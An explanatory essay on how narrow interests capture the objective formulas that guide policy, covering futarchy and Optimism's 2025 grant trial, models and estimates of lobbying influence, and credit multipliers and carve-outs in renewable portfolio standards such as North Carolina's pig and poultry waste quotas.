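# How special interests capture the objectives that guide policy and automated systems

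## Governing by a stated objective, and what it means to capture one

In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2007), the economist Robin Hanson proposed a form of government in which elected representatives would write a formula for national welfare and betting markets would choose the policies that raise it. He noted that representatives who wanted a certain road could add a term to the formula that is large if the road exists as specified and zero otherwise, which would force the markets to favour the road.

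Governments, regulators and companies often write down the result they want as a formula and leave another person or an automated system to find the option that scores best. This can be done without betting markets. Outcome-based governance is the general term for choosing policies by their expected or measured effect on a stated objective. It lets people settle their goals in one place and then use evidence to argue about how to reach them. It also gives special interests a reason to try to change the formula, because whoever can change it can get a particular decision without having to defend that decision.

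An objective function is a formula that turns outcomes into one score, which a decision-maker or machine then tries to raise. The simplest kind is a weighted sum. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the measured outcomes of an option, its score is

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each component, such as income or life expectancy, is a term. Each w is a weight, the number that sets how much a term counts relative to the others. The optimiser is whatever picks the highest-scoring option, such as a betting market, an agency, a regulated firm or an algorithm.

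Suppose a city compares two plans. Plan A raises yearly income by £300 per person, and plan B raises it by £100 and adds a tenth of a year to life expectancy. If the council gives each pound a weight of 1 and each year of life a weight of 1,000, A scores 300 and B scores 200. If it raises the weight on a year of life to 3,000, B scores 400 and wins, although the plans and their effects are the same. Hanson gives a more realistic example, in which a central bank's objective is the sum, over the next forty quarters, of the growth rate minus unemployment minus inflation, with a further deduction for abrupt changes in any of them. He observes that specialists disagree somewhat about those weights, but mostly about which interest rate would produce a good score.

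### How futarchy works

Hanson calls his proposal futarchy. It rests on three assumptions: that democracies fail largely because they do not gather the information people already have, that speculative markets gather information better than any other institution, and that one can tell a rich, contented nation from a poor, miserable one after the fact. To support the second, he cites evidence such as election betting markets, which were more accurate than major national polls in 451 of 596 comparisons.

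The legislature first defines national welfare, W, and oversees its measurement in later years. When somebody proposes a policy, two markets open for trading an asset that will eventually pay out in proportion to measured welfare. Trades in one market stand only if the policy passes, and trades in the other stand only if it fails. The exchange cancels the trades that don't stand and returns the original assets to the traders. A trader in the "passes" market can therefore ignore every future in which the policy fails, so the price there estimates E[W|N], expected welfare under the new policy N. Likewise, the price in the other market estimates E[W|Q], expected welfare under the status quo Q.

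If W runs from 0 to 1 and the prices settle at 0.62 with the policy and 0.60 without it, traders expect the policy to help. The policy becomes law if the gap is clear. In Hanson's illustration, a clear gap is at least twice the bid-ask spread (the distance between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell) in both markets, averaged over each of two consecutive weeks. With spreads of 0.005, a gap of 0.02 would pass easily.

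All the political choices move into the definition of W. In *Futarchy*, Hanson writes that the system could produce anything from extreme socialism to an extremely small state, depending on what voters ask for and what speculators think would deliver it. He calls his own placeholder for W "GDP+", an improved version of gross domestic product. The simplest version takes the square root of GDP in each period and averages it over the indefinite future, with a discount of a few percent a year. A second version splits the population into groups, by region, ethnicity, age or income, and adds up the square roots of each group's share. Because a square root grows more slowly as the number increases, this version rewards spreading income more evenly. If two groups share a total of 500, a split of 100 and 400 scores 10 + 20 = 30, while an equal split scores about 31.6. Richer versions could include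 lifespan, leisure, environmental quality, cultural achievement and happiness, or the welfare of foreigners and animals. Hanson suggests, for instance, a relative weight of 10% for any person anywhere and 50% for allies and likely immigrants. In *Ways to Choose A Futarchy Welfare Measure*, he explains that the legislature would keep amending the formula through ordinary bills.

### A trial in 2025

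No country has adopted futarchy. The closest thing to a public test has come from blockchain organisations, which hold shared funds and need a way to award grants. Optimism, which runs a blockchain network in a linked group called the Superchain, held a contest in early 2025. Its only objective was to increase "total value locked" (TVL), the dollar value of the assets that users have deposited in a project's software. Five projects would each receive 100,000 OP tokens. The announcement and *Futarchy in decentralized science* (Weidener and Shilina, 2025) both give the number of candidates as 23, but Optimism's later account of the results gives 22.

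Forecasters bet with play tokens on how much each project's TVL would rise over 84 days if it received a grant, and the five projects with the highest forecasts won. Optimism's Grants Council, a committee, picked its own five from the same candidates for comparison. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, 430 forecasters took part after the organisers had removed 4,122 suspected bots. The two methods agreed on two projects. The market's picks gained about $32.5 million more TVL than the council's, mainly because of Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of selection. This is weak evidence that the market chose better, because only three picks on each side differed. A respondent who had voted in the council's process also objected that the council had received little more than a list of names. Optimism replied that the council had been free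 to run its review as usual.

The forecasts were poor. They implied a combined rise of about $239 million for the five winners, which Optimism judged roughly $200 million too high. The market's favourite, Rocket Pool, stayed at zero, apparently because people were confused about which deposits the definition covered. It is also unclear whether the grants had any effect. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* compared the five funded projects with the 17 unfunded ones and found an apparent gain that was no longer statistically significant once the analysts allowed for each project's earlier trend.

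Part of the problem was that forecasters estimated only how much a project would grow with a grant, not how much it would grow without one, so a project that was expanding anyway could win. The Uniswap Foundation corrected this in a smaller trial in July 2025, with four lending projects and one grant of $100,000. Geer (2025) reports that 29 forecasters traded in "funded" and "not funded" markets for each project, and the grant went to Morpho, which had the largest difference between its two forecasts. Morpho's TVL was later 11.8% above expectations, though nobody could observe what it would have been without the grant.

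Optimism made Superchain TVL its "North Star metric" for the season before any betting began. The contest therefore tested how well a market pursues a given objective, and it provides little evidence about what happens when the candidates help write that objective.

### The same structure under other names

Futarchy remains rare, but many other systems also separate a formula from the party that acts on it. In a cost-benefit test, a government department puts a money value on each scheme's expected gains and losses and favours the scheme with the largest net benefit. In health appraisal, an expert committee compares treatments by how much healthy life each one yields for its cost. Under an energy standard, electricity suppliers must get a share of their power from qualifying sources, and they look for the cheapest way to comply. On social networks, a ranking algorithm decides which posts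 a user sees. According to PPC Land, X's published code estimates the chance that a user will like, repost, block or report a post, weights each estimate positively or negatively, and combines them into one score.

The optimisers in these four cases are a department, a committee, a set of firms and a piece of software, and they differ a good deal in their discretion. A committee can notice that a formula gives an absurd answer and reject it, while a ranking algorithm will apply an absurd weight to every post until an engineer changes it.

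### What counts as capture

A narrow interest is a small group that gains much from a decision while the losses are spread over many others. Capturing an objective means shaping the objective function to serve such a group at the expense of the purpose for which people adopted it. The most obvious way to do this is through a specific term, which mainly one project, firm, product or group can raise, like the term for Hanson's road. A less visible way is through a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for another that is harder to measure or to name openly. Every formula needs proxies and most are legitimate, so it is hard to spot one that serves a narrow interest.

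"Regulatory capture" usually means that officials apply a rule in favour of the industry they oversee, by inspecting it gently or granting it exemptions. The rule itself may be sound. When an interest group has captured the objective, even honest and diligent officials will deliver what the group wanted, so replacing them does not solve the problem.

People can also game a measure that was chosen in good faith. Rethink Priorities' *Issues with futarchy* cites Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Hanson's example is the proverbial Soviet factory that was rewarded by the ton of nails and so produced a few enormous ones. He concedes that futarchy would have the same weakness, because speculators would approve policies that raise the error in measured welfare just as readily as policies that raise welfare itself. But the factory manager did not write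 the target. People who game a measure exploit the gap between it and its purpose, while people who capture it influence the formula itself. In the Optimism contest, one group of participants complained that teams could easily coordinate bets on their own project. Those teams would be gaming the market without changing the metric. The distinction is less clear when a firm that profits from a flaw in a measure lobbies to keep the flaw, but capture seems the better word for that.

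Open disagreement about values is different from capture. Someone who argues that foreigners deserve a weight of 50% rather than 10% wants a change that would benefit some people, but the argument is about the formula's purpose. A term that benefits only a few people isn't necessarily evidence of capture either, since a health objective may well need a term for patients with a rare disease. Hanson suggests a harder case, in which a government that must placate groups powerful enough to overthrow it could raise the weight on outcomes they favour instead of giving them money or local projects. The government might have a good excuse, but this would still be capture as defined here, even if everybody knew about it, because the weight would be set by the group's power rather than the outcome's worth.

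### Why better forecasts would not help

People have long disputed whether futarchy's prices can be trusted, because traders estimate welfare in the futures where a policy passes, which may differ from the welfare the policy causes. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson discusses an experiment that Bolton Bailey ran on a puzzle by the blogger Dynomight. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. The organisers flip whichever coin has the higher price and cancel bets on the other, but a day before the market closes they reveal which kind of coin B is. Coin A was the better choice at the start, yet traders priced B far above it, because bets on B would mostly stand only if B turned out to be the always-heads coin. Hanson accepts the result but replies that the bias arises only when prices form first, then information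 arrives, and then someone decides. He would avoid it by announcing the moment of decision just beforehand and letting informed insiders trade.

That exchange has no bearing on capture, whoever is right. Even a market that forecast every consequence of every policy perfectly could serve a captured objective. If the welfare formula contained a term for one road, the market would correctly forecast that building the road raises the score, and the road would go ahead. Greater accuracy only makes the captured objective more certain to prevail. In a debate with Hanson, the legal scholar Michael Abramowicz distinguished errors in estimating the consequences of policies from errors the legislature might make in defining GDP+. Markets can reduce the first kind of error but cannot correct the second.

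### Three questions to ask of a term

People rarely record their motives, so one usually has to judge a suspect term by its form and effects. It helps to ask who gains from it, whether the stated public reason explains its exact form, and whether an equally deserving alternative would get the same treatment. The term for the road fails all three tests. The road's builders and the owners of nearby land gain from it. The public reason, presumably shorter journeys, would justify a term for travel time, but not one that stays at zero unless this road exists. Another road that saved as much time would earn nothing.

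Real cases are seldom so easy, as the Optimism metric shows. It counted deposits on eleven named networks, including Polynomial. A candidate of the same name took the fifth and last funded place with a forecast of $41.2 million, almost level with the sixth, so it may well have gained from the list. The stated reason for the list was to measure growth on the major Superchain networks, but a minimum size would have better explained the choice of those eleven. Nothing in Optimism's posts suggests that anyone drew up the list with a candidate in mind, and the same definition applied to every project. To settle the matter, we would need to know whether a rival's network of similar size would also have been listed.

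## How one specific term decides a policy, and who gets such terms written

A little arithmetic shows how the term for Hanson's road would overrule the rest of a welfare formula. Suppose the formula measured what the public wants before anyone tampered with it, and call the score it gave then honest welfare. The road lowers honest welfare by c, because it costs taxpayers more than it saves drivers. Legislators now add the term for the road and make it worth b. Building the road changes the published index by b − c, so the road passes whenever

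b > c + m

where m is the margin by which the markets must favour a policy before it becomes law.

With c = 2, b = 3 and a margin of 0.5, the index rises by 1 and the road goes ahead, but honest welfare falls by 2. Anyone who follows the index may well conclude that the country is better off.

Nothing in the formula limits b. A legislature that pays for a road out of a budget has to find the money, but it can raise b from 3 to 30 without spending anything. If it is unsure how bad the road is, it has an incentive to pick a large number. The weight then becomes an order to build the road and no longer expresses how much anybody values it.

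A large weight also distorts other decisions. For example, a proposal to weaken landowners' rights of appeal might raise the chance of the road from 50% to 70%. With b = 3, the road adds 1 to the index, so the higher chance adds 0.2, and the markets would approve the proposal even if it did up to 0.2 of harm to landowners (ignoring the margin). With b = 30, the road adds 28, and the limit rises to 5.6.

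### When the bonus grows with the quantity

Many terms give a bonus in proportion to quantity. For example, a legislature might add a bonus of b for every extra thousand tonnes of domestic steel. Let x be the number of these thousand-tonne units beyond what honest welfare would justify, and let the resulting loss of honest welfare be kx²/2. The first few units then do little harm, but each additional unit does more than the one before, and k sets how quickly the harm grows.

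The optimiser maximises bx − kx²/2. One more unit adds b to the index and costs kx, so the optimiser stops where the two are equal, at x = b/k. Putting that quantity into the cost gives

loss = k(b/k)²/2 = b²/2k

If k = 1, a bonus of 2 produces 2 extra units and a welfare loss of 2. A bonus of 4 produces 4 extra units and a loss of 8. Doubling the bonus doubles the extra quantity and quadruples the loss. The published index rises by b²/k − b²/2k = b²/2k, which is exactly how much welfare falls.

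A bonus of 1 would not have been enough to get the road built. Here even a tiny bonus changes the decision, though it does little damage, because a bonus one-tenth the size causes one-hundredth of the loss. But a steelmaker that earns the same profit on every unit doubles its profit when the bonus doubles, and it has no reason to care that the public's loss quadruples. The damage is worst where output is easy to expand. With k = 0.5, a bonus of 4 produces 8 units and a loss of 16.

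The squared cost is an assumption, but a fairly safe one for small departures from the best choice, where slightly too much of something rarely matters. For large departures, the true cost might grow faster or more slowly than the square.

### Trading votes for terms

A narrow interest group cannot put a term into a formula on its own, because the formula needs a majority in the legislature. Vote trading is one way to win that majority.

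Suppose each of five equal-sized districts has a project that would give it 10 and cost every district, itself included, 3. Each project costs 15 in total to produce 10, and on its own it would lose by four votes to one. But if three representatives agree to back one another's projects, each of their districts receives 10 and pays 9, for a net gain of 1, while the other two pay 9 and receive nothing. The package passes by three votes to two. The three districts gain 3 in total and the other two lose 18, which leaves the five districts 15 worse off. The three gain only because the other two get no projects. If all five projects were included, every district would pay 15 and receive 10.

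Under futarchy, the three representatives would each put a term into the formula. Each project lowers honest welfare by 5, so each term must be worth more than 5 plus the margin. If each is worth 6, the three projects together raise the index by 3 while lowering honest welfare by 15. The representatives vote only once, on the formula, and the markets then approve the projects because each one raises the index.

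Whoever drafts the package can get more than an equal share. *What Governments Maximize and Why* (Gawande, Krishna and Olarreaga, 2009) describes a legislature in which one member proposes a slate of tariffs and needs a majority to pass it. The proposer has to offer each partner only as much as the partner would get if the proposal failed. In the five-district example, if the proposer shrinks the two partners' projects to three-quarters of their size, with costs and benefits in proportion, the partners break even, the proposer's district gains 2.5 instead of 1, and each district outside the majority loses 7.5.

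### Why the losers rarely organise

In theory, the outsiders should be able to stop the original package, because they lose 18 in total and its supporters gain only 3. One outsider could pay a supporter 2 to change sides, and both would be better off. The supporter would have 2 instead of 1, and the outsider would lose 2 instead of 9. If bargaining were free and everyone kept their promises, wasteful packages would seldom survive.

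The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation of why they survive. In his entry on *collective action* (2008) in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, he considers farmers who would all gain from a tariff on their crop. A farmer gets the higher price whether or not he pays dues to the organisation campaigning for it, and his dues alone are most unlikely to decide whether the campaign succeeds. So a self-interested farmer doesn't pay, even though all the farmers would be better off if they all did.

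This problem gets worse as the group gets larger. If two large firms in an industry would gain equally from a tax loophole, each gets half the benefit of its own lobbying, which may be reason enough to start. Each also notices what the other does, so they can bargain over sharing the cost. In a group of a million equal members, each gets a millionth of the benefit, and nobody can tell whether any one of them has contributed.

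Suppose a term in a welfare formula is worth £10 million to one company and costs ten million people £2 each. The public loses twice what the company gains. The company could sensibly spend several million pounds to secure the term, but a citizen who studies the formula for an evening can save £2 at most, and only if that citizen's objection is decisive. As Olson points out, consumers have a common interest in opposing laws that raise producers' prices, yet most consumers in every major country belong to no organisation that works mainly for them. The same is true of most taxpayers.

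Large groups sometimes organise, usually by offering what Olson calls selective incentives, which reward people who contribute or penalise people who don't. Unions make membership a condition of employment. Professional associations offer journals, referrals and insurance, and some American farm organisations deduct dues from the rebates that cooperatives pay their members. Established groups find this much easier than newcomers. A company that might enter an industry in five years has no members, cooperative or workplace through which to collect money. Specific terms therefore probably favour existing industries and technologies more often than ones that might replace them.

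### How contributions change the weights

Olson's account helps to identify who will try to change an objective, but not how far they will succeed. The economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman built a model of this, using trade policy as their example. In Grossman and Helpman's *Protection for Sale* (1994), each organised industry offers the government a schedule of political contributions, which states how much it will pay for each policy the government might choose. The government wants contributions, but it also cares about public welfare. It therefore maximises

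G = aW + C

where W is the welfare of the whole population, C is total contributions and a is the weight on a dollar of welfare relative to a dollar of contributions. If a = 10, the government demands at least $10 for every dollar of harm it does to the public.

Consider one industry that lobbies. It must pay the government at least a times the public loss its policy causes, so it will ask for a bigger favour only as long as its members' extra gain exceeds a times the extra loss. The resulting policy maximises aW plus the members' own welfare. But the members are citizens too, and W already includes them. Separating them from everybody else gives

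a(W_members + W_others) + W_members = (1 + a)W_members + aW_others

The government therefore acts as if a dollar to a member of the organised group were worth (1 + a)/a times a dollar to anyone else. If a = 1, members count double. If a = 10, they count 1.1 times as much, and if a = 100, only 1.01 times. Contributions have the same effect on policy as an increase in the group's weight, even if nobody amends an official formula.

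They distort policy only because some people have no lobby. If every citizen belonged to one, everybody would have the same weight, 1 + a, and the model would predict free trade.

The model also predicts which industries will get the most protection. In the simplified version that Gawande and colleagues use, where every industry lobbies but lobby members are a tiny share of the population, a tariff of t satisfies

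t/(1 + t) = (1/a)(z/e)

Here z is the industry's output divided by imports of the same good, and e is the elasticity of import demand, roughly the percentage by which imports fall when their price rises by 1%. An industry that produces four times as much as the country imports, with an elasticity of 2, would get a tariff of 25% if a = 10 and about 3% if a = 70. Higher output raises the tariff because producers earn the higher price on everything they sell. The tariff is lower when elasticity is high because it would prevent a lot of worthwhile trade, just as a low k made the steel bonus more damaging.

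### How large is the extra weight?

Goldberg and Maggi's *Protection for Sale: An Empirical Investigation* (1999) tested the model on American manufacturing in 1983. They measured protection by the share of an industry's imports that faced barriers other than tariffs, such as quotas and antidumping duties. They treated industries with large campaign contributions as organised, including machinery, chemicals and transport equipment. They treated industries such as toys, leather goods and musical instruments as unorganised.

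Protection differed between the two groups broadly as the model predicts, although one of its three predictions found only weak support. The size of the weights was surprising. Goldberg and Maggi write the government's objective as βW + (1 − β)C and estimate β to be between 0.981 and 0.986, depending on how they convert their measure of barriers into tariffs. Since a = β/(1 − β), the ratio (1 + a)/a equals 1/β. The government therefore valued a dollar to a member of an organised group as much as about $1.01 to $1.02 to anybody else.

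Goldberg and Maggi attribute this remarkably small premium to the openness of the American economy, since the average share of imports facing such barriers was only 13%. They could still reject the hypothesis that the government cared only about welfare. They also estimated that lobbies represented between 84% and 88% of the population, which seems hard to reconcile with Olson's view that consumers are unorganised. But that estimate is very imprecise. In one version, the 95% confidence interval runs from 41% to 126%, even though a share of the population can't exceed 100%.

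Later estimates imply larger premiums. Gawande and colleagues estimated *a* for 54 countries from tariffs in 28 industries between 1988 and 2000. The last column below follows from their figures and those of Goldberg and Maggi.

| Estimate | a | Value of a dollar to an organised group, relative to others |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Goldberg and Maggi | about 52 to 70 | 1.01 to 1.02 |
| United States, Gawande and colleagues | over 26 | less than 1.04 |
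| United States, same study, allowing for workers' wages | under 7 | more than 1.14 |
| India | 2.72 | 1.37 |
| Bangladesh | 0.16 | 7.25 |
| Nepal | 0.06 | about 17.7 |

The ranking of countries seems plausible and agrees fairly well with an index of perceived corruption (a rank correlation of 0.67). The individual estimates seem less reliable. The American estimate fell from over 26 to under 7 when Gawande and colleagues allowed that governments might use tariffs to protect low-paid workers, an adjustment they call ad hoc. The study's use of tariff data is also questionable, because governments set tariffs partly through international negotiations, and the model describes a government acting alone. Goldberg and Maggi avoided tariffs for that reason.

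A more basic doubt about the method is that the usual statistical test can support Grossman and Helpman's model even when nobody bids for protection. *Protection for Sale or Surge Protection?* (Imai, Katayama and Krishna, 2006) applied the test to a simulated world in which organised industries get quotas whenever imports surge, without any bidding, and the results were consistent with the model. So the finding that organised industries get a different pattern of protection is reasonably secure, but the small premium depends on the model's account of how they get it.

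A small premium would not show that special interests rarely matter. The estimates are averages across manufacturing industries, and a government could treat most industries almost equally while granting one a very valuable exception. They also concern trade barriers, which foreign exporters and domestic importers have good reason to fight. An obscure term in a formula may face no such opposition.

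### Do rival groups keep each other in check?

The economist Gary Becker's *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983) argues that more wasteful subsidies meet more opposition. It treats policy as the outcome of a contest between groups that want subsidies and the taxpayers who would fund them. If a subsidy loses value in the transfer, the recipients gain less for every pound the taxpayers lose, so the recipients have less reason to press for it and the taxpayers have more reason to resist.

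If a district project took 10 from the public and gave 10 to one district, each side would have reason to spend up to 10 fighting over it. The actual projects take 15 to give 10, so the losers could afford to outspend the winners by half. The steel bonus shows why even a successful lobby might stop short of an extreme demand. The firm's profit grows in proportion to the bonus, but the net loss grows with its square, so doubling the bonus doubles the waste per pound of profit. A very large bonus would therefore give its opponents a strong reason to fight it.

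Becker uses this reasoning to explain why the same political system can both correct market failures and favour powerful groups. A policy that creates more value than it costs has an advantage in the contest, but a well-organised group can still win with one that doesn't. His argument is a good reason not to assume that every conceivable specific term will end up in an objective.

But that argument is about groups that exert pressure, and Olson's point is that many losers exert none. The winners' choice of method may also weaken the check. Grossman and Helpman explain why lobbies may in some cases prefer the government to transfer income through trade policy even when more efficient means are available. A government can also win over a rival with concessions. According to *Inside the West Wing* (2022), which models lobbying as a contest, the Obama administration conceded one issue to the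 pharmaceutical industry to win other battles over its health law. The paper cites leaked emails about advertising spending as direct evidence of the exchange. The industry would have been a powerful check if it had opposed the law, but the administration had good reason to prevent that with a concession.

### The return on lobbying for one tax provision

Lobbying should not be extremely profitable if opponents regularly match the efforts of special interests. Researchers can rarely measure the profit, because company tax returns are confidential and most laws affect firms in too many ways. The American Jobs Creation Act of 2004 was an exception. It gave companies a one-time chance to bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of just over 5% instead of 35%, as the radio station KIOS explained.

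*Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) uses audited tax disclosures to compare what companies spent on lobbying with what they saved. The firms that lobbied for the provision gained more than $220 for every dollar spent, a return of 22,000%. In total, they spent $283 million and gained $62 billion, according to the title of a blog post, *$283M Lobbying Cost; $62B Benefit; ROI = 22,000%* (2009). The drug company Eli Lilly acknowledged spending $8.52 million in 2003 and 2004 to lobby for the tax break and saved more than $2 billion, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby?* (2009).

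These figures almost certainly overstate what the lobbying achieved. They compare total savings with total spending, which assumes that nobody would have saved anything without lobbying. Companies with large profits abroad had more to gain from the provision and therefore more reason to lobby, so savings and spending would rise together even if lobbying had no effect. The figures also cover only a campaign that succeeded. If firms spent the same amount on each of ten provisions and only this one passed, the return on all ten would be $22 per dollar, which is still high. Stephen Mazza, one of the researchers, told The Christian Science Monitor that nobody knows whether such returns are the norm.

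*Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004* (Chen, Gunny and Ramanna, 2014) tries to separate the effect of lobbying from other reasons a firm might benefit. It predicts each firm's lobbying from factors that should not directly affect its tax savings, then relates the savings only to the predicted part. For the median firm in the sample, an extra $1 million of lobbying was associated with about $32 million in tax savings. This estimate is better than the earlier one and roughly a seventh of its size. It is still unclear what the extra million bought, since the provision offered the same low rate to hundreds of multinational companies, including those that had not lobbied for it.

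Even $32 per dollar is far more than Grossman and Helpman's model would suggest. Suppose a lobby gains g from each unit of a favour, and x units cost the public kx²/2. The least the lobby can pay the government is a times that cost, or akx²/2, so it asks for more until g = akx. Its total gain, gx, is then akx², so in this simple case it gets back $2 for every dollar it pays, whatever the value of a.

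The comparison is loose because the model measures what a policymaker receives, whereas the studies measure what companies spend on lobbying, much of which pays lobbyists for their time. Some legislators may also have needed little persuading because they believed the tax break would create jobs. But a return this large suggests that taxpayers put up little of the resistance Becker describes. A specific term in an objective could be just as cheap to obtain, at least where the people it harms don't know about it.

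### Would this be any worse than ordinary democracy?

Hanson suggests that courts might strike out terms like the one for the road, or that the public might come to see them as scandalous. He adds that at worst the new system would revert to something like familiar democracy.

For a single road he is largely right. Three representatives who can put their projects into a formula can also vote for the projects directly, and the public loses 15 either way. The formula might even help opponents, because the weight given to special interests, which is usually hidden in ordinary politics, would be written down. Goldberg and Maggi needed a model and a year of trade data to infer the weight that American policymakers gave to organised groups. If the welfare index contained a term for the road, any critic could subtract the road's 3 points from the reported gain of 1 and show that the country was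 2 points worse off.

That advantage depends on someone recognising the term and working out its effect. A bill for a road names the road and has a price, and reporters can ask about both on the day of the vote. A term, however, may enter the formula long before anyone proposes the policy it favours, and its weight means little to anyone who doesn't know the units, the other weights and the policy's likely effects. When the decision comes, it looks like an expert finding that the policy raises welfare, and legislators can point out that they never voted for it.

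*Special Interest Groups and Economic Policy* (2000) extends Grossman and Helpman's model to elections. Parties in the model value contributions because advertising sways voters who know little about the issues, and they give more weight to public welfare when more voters are well informed. As Gawande and colleagues set out the model, the weight on welfare is proportional to (1 − α)/α, where α is the uninformed share of voters. If that share rises from a half to three-quarters, the weight falls by two-thirds. Their data offer some support, since governments in more literate and more urban countries appear to care more about welfare, although the literacy result disappears when the researchers give more weight to the countries with the most precise estimates. Literacy is a crude measure of political knowledge, and no one has measured how many voters would understand a national welfare formula,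 though probably very few would.

A term can also last longer than a budget decision. Money for a road runs out when the road is finished, and the tax holiday of 2004 applied only once. A bonus in the formula keeps affecting decisions until a new majority removes it, and by then the firms that benefit will have invested in reliance on it and have good reason to defend it. Ordinary tax laws and subsidies can persist in the same way, and Hanson's legislature could always repeal the term. The prospect of repeal might even weaken a term from the start. Hanson mentions a version of his scheme in which each year's total welfare depends partly on how the legislature will define welfare the year after. If traders saw only a 60% chance that the road's 3 points would still count, they would value the term at 1.8, and the road would fail. Its supporters could respond by making the term worth 5, which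 traders would value at 3.

The greatest difference from ordinary democracy is that under futarchy a proposal becomes law automatically when there is a clear gap in prices. In an ordinary democracy, after a legislature votes for a wasteful project, a finance ministry can refuse the money, a president can veto it, or an official can point out that the costs have doubled. Gawande and colleagues find that governments with more checks of this kind tend to put more weight on welfare, though this result depends on which other factors they include. Hanson says that welfare should consist mainly of desired outcomes, which ought to exclude most roads, but he also allows it to include actions that people consider good or bad in themselves, and a determined legislature could claim that the road is one of these.

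Automatic execution also makes mistakes about the size of a term more harmful. Suppose legislators want 2 extra units of domestic steel and believe that k = 2. They could order 2 units directly or write a bonus of 4 into the formula, expecting a loss of 4 either way. If output turns out to be easier to expand and k is only 1, the direct order still produces 2 units, with a loss of 2, but the bonus produces 4 units, with a loss of 8. The legislators could have prevented this by capping the number of units that earn the bonus, but the steelmakers would have had no reason to ask for a cap.

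## Explicit favours: carve-outs, bonus credits and multipliers

A state that wants to favour one kind of electricity can require a fixed quantity of it or give a bonus for every unit. American states have openly used both methods in laws called renewable portfolio standards.

A renewable portfolio standard requires electricity suppliers to get a minimum share of the power they sell from approved sources. The owner of an approved plant earns one renewable energy certificate for each megawatt-hour (MWh) the plant generates, and can sell the certificate with the electricity or separately. A supplier that sells 10 million MWh a year under a 12.5% standard must hand in 1.25 million certificates. It can build its own plants, buy power from other owners' plants, or buy only the certificates, and it will normally choose the cheapest option.

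A carve-out reserves part of the target for one source or technology, such as solar panels. A multiplier counts one unit from a favoured source as more than one. By June 2018, 21 of the 29 states with a renewable portfolio standard had adopted at least one of these devices (Lips 2018, *Credit Multipliers in Renewable Portfolio Standards*). Lawmakers usually adopt them because they want a wider mix, and suppliers might otherwise meet a single target with a few large, cheap installations.

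A carve-out fixes the quantity and customers pay what it costs, whereas a multiplier fixes the size of the favour and lets suppliers choose the quantity, which may be zero. Delaware counted each MWh of offshore wind as 3.5 MWh, the largest multiplier in any state, but the offer expired in 2017 before anyone had built an eligible wind farm.

### What a triple credit does to the total

Let T be the number of certificates a supplier needs, and x the number of MWh it gets from a source that earns m certificates for each one. That source provides mx certificates, so the supplier needs only T − mx from ordinary plants. Total renewable generation is

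x + (T − mx) = T − (m − 1)x

With a triple credit, m = 3, so each MWh from the favoured source replaces three ordinary ones and the total falls by two. If the supplier above gets 100,000 MWh from the favoured source, total renewable generation falls by 16%, from 1.25 million MWh to 1.05 million. The true renewable share is 10.5%, although the supplier has complied with a 12.5% standard. If the favoured source filled the whole target, the true share would be about 4.2%.

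This assumes that suppliers stop at the legal minimum. Where wind or solar power is cheap enough to build anyway, the multiplier reduces the legal requirement but may have little effect on what gets built.

The multiplier also determines how much extra a favoured plant's power can cost. If certificates sell for $5, an ordinary plant can compete only if its power costs no more than $5 per MWh above the market price of electricity. A plant with a triple credit earns $15 in certificates per MWh, so its power can cost up to $15 above the market price. Customers may therefore pay a $15 premium for one renewable MWh when the same money would have bought three. This is worthwhile only if the favoured source has some other benefit worth at least $10 per MWh.

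According to Lips, credits created by multipliers filled 8% of Michigan's requirement in 2017, more than solar power and landfill gas combined. In Delaware, the utility Delmarva Power turned 16,091 solar certificates into 49,604 in one year. Both states also give a 10% bonus for equipment made in the state and another for using a local workforce, though a solar panel made in Michigan generates no more power than an identical one made in Ohio. These small bonuses support local jobs through a formula that is supposed to measure renewable energy.

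### North Carolina's quotas for pig and poultry waste

In August 2007, North Carolina became the first state in the Southeast to adopt a renewable portfolio standard. The requirement for its large private utilities began at 3% in 2012 and reached 12.5% in 2021. For cooperatives and town-owned suppliers, the requirement stops at 10%. The General Assembly's current text, *Clean Energy and Energy Efficiency Portfolio Standard (CEPS)*, reserves part of that total for three sources. From 2018, solar energy and pig waste must each supply 0.2% of all electricity sold. Poultry waste has a fixed quota, which starts at 170,000 MWh and rises to 900,000 MWh.

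Biodiesel Magazine's *Regs and Bacon* puts the full pig-waste quota at 284,000 MWh. On that basis, the two waste quotas together come to about 0.8% of the state's electricity. No other state had similar quotas, according to The National Provisioner's *NC electricity producers to meet target for generating electricity from poultry waste* (2014).

Pig farms can meet the quota by letting bacteria break down manure in a closed tank called a digester. This produces biogas, mostly methane, which can fuel a generator on site or be piped to a gas-fired power station. Poultry litter is harder to digest because it contains more nitrogen and gives off more ammonia. Canary Media's *Why North Carolina's poultry industry isn't creating biogas like hog farms are* reported only half a dozen poultry digesters in the country, none in North Carolina.

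The law caps what customers can be charged for the standard, currently at $27 a year for a household. The state's Utilities Commission has ruled that a supplier that cannot meet every requirement within the cap must put the reserved quotas before the general target. Such a supplier would therefore have to give up cheaper renewable power to keep buying power from pig waste.

The commission can also delay any part of the standard if suppliers have made a reasonable effort and a delay is in the public interest. It has often done so. The table compares the quotas in the law with those left after the delays described in the North Carolina Utilities Commission's *Annual Report Regarding Renewable Energy and Energy Efficiency Portfolio Standard* (2021).

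| Year | Pig waste, in the law | Pig waste, after delays | Poultry waste, in the law (MWh) | Poultry waste, after delays (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 0.07% | none | 170,000 | none |
| 2013 | 0.07% | none | 700,000 | none |
| 2014 | 0.07% | none | 900,000 | 170,000 |
| 2015 to 2017 | 0.14% | none | 900,000 | 170,000 |
| 2018 | 0.20% | 0.02% | 900,000 | 300,000 |
| 2019 | 0.20% | 0.04% | 900,000 | 500,000 |
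| 2020 | 0.20% | 0.07% | 900,000 | 700,000 |

From 2018 to 2020, the delayed pig-waste targets applied only to the three private utilities, and other suppliers had no pig-waste obligation. The utilities reached the 2012 target eight years late. Year after year, the commission gave much the same reasons for the delays: the technology was immature and the plants kept having operational problems. Even the 170,000 MWh of poultry power depended partly on a separate triple credit for plants at a "cleanfields" industrial park.

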